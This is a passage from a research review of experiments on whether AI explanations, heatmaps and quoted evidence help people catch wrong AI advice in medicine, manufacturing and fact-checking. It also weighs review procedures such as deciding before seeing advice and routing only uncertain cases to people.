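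Most of the damage came from the wrong advice itself, since students who saw it gave the right drug only 14.3% even without an explanation. But explanations pulled students further towards advice that contradicted their first answer, whether that advice was right or wrong. Among students whose first answer was right, those who then saw wrong advice gave the right drug 35.7% on average without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Among students whose first answer was wrong, those who then saw right advice gave the right drug 74.6% without an explanation and 88.4% with one.

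Khanna and colleagues also tested whether expressing uncertainty helps. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw the model's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 with the probabilities. They conclude that probabilities make the harm worse, but the standard errors are large enough that the two losses may not really differ. Even with explanations, students given wrong advice chose the right drug more often when they saw probabilities than when they saw a single recommendation (11.6% of the time against 7.3%). When the advice was right, they chose the right drug slightly less often with probabilities (91.7% against 95.6%). Showing a second option therefore looks like a reasonable precaution where missed errors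 have very serious consequences.

The results resemble those of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, in which explanations also failed to help people tell right advice from wrong. That paper suggests explanations may fail because learning how a system reached its answer gives a person no new evidence about whether the answer is correct.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 entries to a competition for global health ideas. They worked alone, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject an entry, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. People screened better with either type of AI help than without it. Here too, adding the rationale made people comply more with the recommendations but did not improve their decisions, and there were signs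 that it led them to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential.

An earlier draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, reports that when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a matter of opinion, a rationale made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow it. When it rejected an entry on factual grounds, they followed it about equally often with and without a rationale. This may be because screeners can look up a fact in the application but have nothing to compare an opinion with. Experts and non-experts reacted in much the same way. Because the quality of an early-stage idea is hard to establish, the study is better evidence about whether people follow the AI than about whether they catch its errors.

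### What faulty explanations do

In these experiments, wrong recommendations came with reasons that supported them. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, deliberately varied the quality of the explanations, randomly assigning 111 junior medical students to different ones. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

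Misleading explanations did more harm when they were more convincing. According to the trade publication EndoAI (2026), on the questions with the most persuasive explanations, 82% of students chose the wrong answer that the explanation argued for, compared with 18% of the control group. On questions with less persuasive explanations, the figures were 42% and 23%. Each explanation was either entirely right or entirely wrong, so the trial may overstate the effect of explanations that contain a single mistake.

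In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with help from an AI whose advice and explanations both contained errors. Explanations improved performance when right advice came with correct explanations and wrong advice with incorrect ones. They reduced performance when right advice came with an explanation full of mistakes. They also reduced it when wrong advice came with a factually correct explanation, because participants were then more likely to agree with the AI.

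The last combination matters for knowledge-based systems, where most of an explanation is often true even though the conclusion is false. Suppose a digitalis adviser correctly states that low potassium makes the heart more sensitive to the drug and correctly reports the patient's potassium level, but then reduces the dose by only half as much as it should. A pharmacist who checks the two true statements may feel they have checked the dose. No study here tested this with a rule trace, but *Fool Me Once?* gives good reason to worry about it.

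Faulty explanations can also harm people's later work. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, asked 160 people to identify the architectural style of buildings. Some had no help, some had AI advice alone, and others had AI advice with either correct or incorrect explanations. People who saw incorrect explanations of correct advice did worse during the task. They also did worse afterwards, when they worked without the AI, because they had learned the wrong features to look for. A reviewer could similarly learn a bad rule from a system and then fail to object when the system applies it.

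It is less clear who is most at risk. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study of primary care physicians and lay people suggesting that explanations can do more harm than good in some situations. In HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, apparently about the same study, co-author Roxana Daneshjou says that people with the least medical knowledge are the most likely to be misled by an explained error. Yet in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, the more competent students lost the most accuracy when the advice was wrong, at least if they were unsure of themselves. Both can be true because people who know little have no right answer to abandon, so their accuracy cannot fall far even if they almost always believe the system.

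*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a frequently cited study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations reduced accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help clinicians recognize the bias. The 9.1 points measure the combined effect of the biased advice and its explanations, so they do not show that adding explanations lowered accuracy further.

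### Heatmaps in a factory and a clinic

Some explanations help people catch errors. The best example is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. All the workers saw an AI's quality score for each board, and half of them, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap highlighting where the AI suspected a defect. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either the AI's score alone or the score and a heatmap.

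| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** | | |
| Followed right predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Median time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s |
| **Radiologists** | | |
| Followed right predictions | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Median time per image | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

In the factory, heatmaps helped workers catch more of the AI's errors and reject fewer of its correct predictions, without slowing them down. They found 93.0% of the defective boards with heatmaps and 82.0% without. Online volunteers with no factory experience improved by a similar amount on the same task.

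The radiologists also made better decisions overall, but only because they followed more right predictions. They overruled slightly fewer wrong ones. Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, so the benefit came from fewer false alarms. If we treat the group averages as one reviewer's rates, sensitivity (d′) rises from about 2.6 to 4.1 for the factory workers but only from 0.8 to 0.9 for the radiologists, who mainly became more inclined to accept the AI's output. The paper attributes its results to people following right predictions and overruling wrong ones more often, but only the factory workers overruled wrong ones more often.

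These experiments are stronger than most because they used experienced professionals, realistic tasks and a control group that received the same advice. Their main weakness is that they included few AI errors. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Five errors are too few to show how well heatmaps would help people catch other errors, however many people take part.

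### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an explanation helped people check the accuracy of sentences written by the language model Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers recruited ten separate groups of about 72 people online and showed each group either none of this material or a different selection of it.

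The main analysis covered the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident. Its verdict was right for only about 60% of them, and unaided people did better. These were the results for some of the groups:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
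| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Two opposing arguments, each with a verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

Quoted evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that improved people's judgement when the AI was right and did not measurably worsen it when the AI was wrong. The full explanation helped more when the AI was right, but the harm it did when the AI was wrong cancelled out much of that benefit. People shown the two opposing arguments may have ignored both.

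The result for evidence alone does not prove that showing evidence is harmless. Jain and colleagues point out that they classified cases by the final verdict and did not check whether the evidence was sound. When the AI reaches a wrong verdict by misinterpreting a sound quotation, a person who reads the quotation may still get the answer right. Misleading evidence might do as much damage as a misleading explanation.

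The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, the unaided accuracy of people from the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. A hospital that tests explanations on new staff could therefore get a different result a year later.

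A follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), tested another form of help on a wider range of tasks, including reading long texts and detecting deception. People saw a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On questions where the model was unsure, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when its preferred answer was right. When that answer was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right. No group saw the two answers without explanations, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the answers.

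### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

The effort needed to check advice may explain why heatmaps helped factory workers catch errors while written reasoning made medical students miss them. According to Spitzer and colleagues, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes the advice easier to verify. Fok and Weld similarly argue that explanations improve people's decisions to the extent that they let people verify the answer.

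A simple calculation makes this more precise. Checking an output is worth a reviewer's time when:

> share of errors the check exposes × chance the output is wrong × cost of a missed error > cost of checking

Suppose that 5% of doses are wrong, and that a busy pharmacist acts as if missing an error costs an hour of work. (The harm to the patient may be far greater, but the pharmacist may not feel it in the middle of a shift.) The pharmacist has three ways to check a dose:

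| Check | Time | Errors exposed | Expected saving | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the dose | 5 minutes | All | 3 minutes | No |
| Compare the listed inputs with the patient's record | 1 minute | Half | 1.5 minutes | Yes |
| Read a fluent rationale | 30 seconds | One in 20 | 9 seconds | No |

The rationale is the quickest to read but the least useful. A good explanation has to be quick to check and likely to look different when the output is wrong. The calculation overstates the rationale's usefulness, because it leaves out the risk that reading the rationale will persuade the pharmacist to accept a bad dose.

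This account fits most of the results. A factory worker can look at the highlighted part of a circuit board and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist can look at the highlighted part of a lung, but still has to do the hard part of the job, deciding whether the shadow there is a lesion. Reading a quotation takes much less time than searching the web for it. The medical students could check the laboratory values in an explanation against the case description, but they needed the knowledge the question was testing to judge the reasoning. In Xu and colleagues' study, suggestions helped most when they made verification easier, for example by narrowing a long text to one specific hypothesis. On tedious tasks, people used wrong suggestions as a shortcut instead of checking them.

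The account could also explain why evidence no longer helped people after practice. Once people are good at finding evidence themselves, they save less work when someone else selects it for them.

However, accounts like this are easy to construct after seeing the results, and none of the experiments described here separately measured the effort of checking. The food study by Buçinca and colleagues fits less well. Comparing a list of ingredients with a photograph of a meal seems easy, yet people caught fewer errors with these lists than with pictures of similar meals. Perhaps the lists were easy to verify but exposed few mistakes about fat content, which would fit the calculation above, but nobody has tested this.

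Applied to four common types of explanation, the account gives these predictions:

| Explanation | Cheap to check | Expensive to check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Whether the inputs are right and the conditions apply to this case | Whether the rule and its thresholds are right | Mostly inference. It fits the insulin study by van der Waa and colleagues, where lay people could not judge the thresholds. |
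| Proof | Whether each premise is true, if the reader knows the subject | A false premise that looks reasonable, or a proof with many premises | Inference. None of the proof studies tested whether readers catch false conclusions. |
| Cited source | Whether the quoted passage supports the claim | Whether the source is reliable, and what other sources say | Measured in fact-checking, where quotations helped inexperienced people. The application to clinical guidelines is inference. |
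| Attribution | Whether a visible fault is present in the highlighted place | Whether a number such as age deserves the weight it received | Measured for images, with a clear gain in catching errors only in the factory. The average effect in Haag's meta-analysis is small. |

A builder could make wrong rules easier to spot by attaching the relevant sentence of a clinical guideline to each rule, since comparing a threshold with a quotation is much quicker than looking it up. The quotation would not help if the guideline was out of date or the expert had quoted the wrong one.

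### Deciding before seeing the advice

Changing what reviewers do with an explanation is an alternative to improving it. Cognitive forcing means making people think before they can accept advice. The simplest method is to make them record their own answer first. Jain and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance.

Having people answer before they see the advice is not enough on its own to protect them when the advice is wrong. Every student in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues answered first, and explanations of wrong advice still did harm. Even students who had written down the right drug moved most of their probability away from it. Answering first may have prevented some of the harm, but the experiment could not test this because it had no group that saw the advice immediately.

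A stricter procedure might work better. If a pharmacist's own dose recommendation differed from the system's by more than a set amount, a second pharmacist could review the case without seeing either explanation. The second pharmacist then could not be swayed by a persuasive explanation, but the procedure would miss errors that the first pharmacist and the system share.

Neither Khanna's nor Jain's study reports how much time deciding first adds. It must add a lot, because the reviewer does the whole job before getting any help. By the figures above, recalculating 40 doses and then spending a minute on each comparison would take four hours, while checking only the inputs would take 40 minutes. Few hospitals could have reviewers decide first for every prescription, so it makes sense to reserve this for drugs like digitalis, where a small error can poison the patient.

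### Showing evidence first, and sending people only some cases

Showing users evidence without a verdict saves them some of this work, because the system still does the searching. In the fact-checking study, this raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and had no significant effect when the AI was wrong. A digitalis adviser could similarly show the patient's latest potassium level, kidney function and the relevant guideline before it reveals a dose. Nobody has tested this with a knowledge-based system, and experienced pharmacists may gain as little from it as the practised fact-checkers did.

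People completed about 15 ratings an hour with evidence, compared with 25 in an earlier round without help. But the earlier round included many easy sentences, so the difference does not measure how much time reading the evidence added.

Jain and colleagues saved far more time by sending people only the sentences about which the AI was unsure and accepting its verdict on the rest. These results use the majority vote of several people:

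| Procedure | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People check everything without help | 80.6% |
| AI checks everything | 87.7% |
| People check the 280 uncertain sentences without help | 89.3% |
| People check the 280 uncertain sentences with evidence | 91.3% |

At the speeds above, one person would need about 76 hours to check every sentence without help, and about 19 hours to check only the uncertain ones with evidence. The accuracy figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences that it was confident about and that no person would check. This procedure is clearly an improvement for producing accurate labels, but as oversight it leaves more than half of the AI's errors unreviewed.

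Sending uncertain cases to people helps catch errors only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In the follow-up by Xu and colleagues, sending uncertain questions to people raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%, and the study was much too small to confirm that difference. The model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and on the deception tasks its confidence was no better than chance at identifying errors. A rule-based program can have the same problem, because it may find strong support for another diagnosis when it has no rule for the patient's disease. A hospital that sends only uncertain cases to reviewers should therefore add a random sample of the confident ones.

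### Explanations on request

Letting reviewers open an explanation when they want one takes little time and exposes fewer people to persuasion, but it works only if they open it in the right cases. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with 208 people who each assessed eight AI verdicts on factual claims. Participants could click to reveal two documents behind each verdict. Some also saw a written explanation, either of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

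Participants most often named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but returned to them if the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it doesn't protect people from a wrong explanation that reads well.

Ease of access probably matters a lot. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the documents opened in the same window and participants had up to five minutes for each claim. In another study they cite, an AI's answers included links to outside sources, and people clicked on at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. Everyone in Warren and colleagues' experiment had to click to see the documents, so it cannot show whether people catch more errors when evidence appears automatically or when it is available on request.

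The system could also show explanations only in some cases. Khanna and colleagues estimate that showing them only when the AI is very confident would achieve 70% of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 52% for always showing them. They calculated this from their data and did not test the procedure, which would fail for a model that is confident when it is wrong. It would also remove the explanation in uncertain cases, where a reviewer has most reason to look for an error. In those cases, it seems better to hide the argument for the system's answer but still show the inputs and sources, so that the reviewer has something to check.
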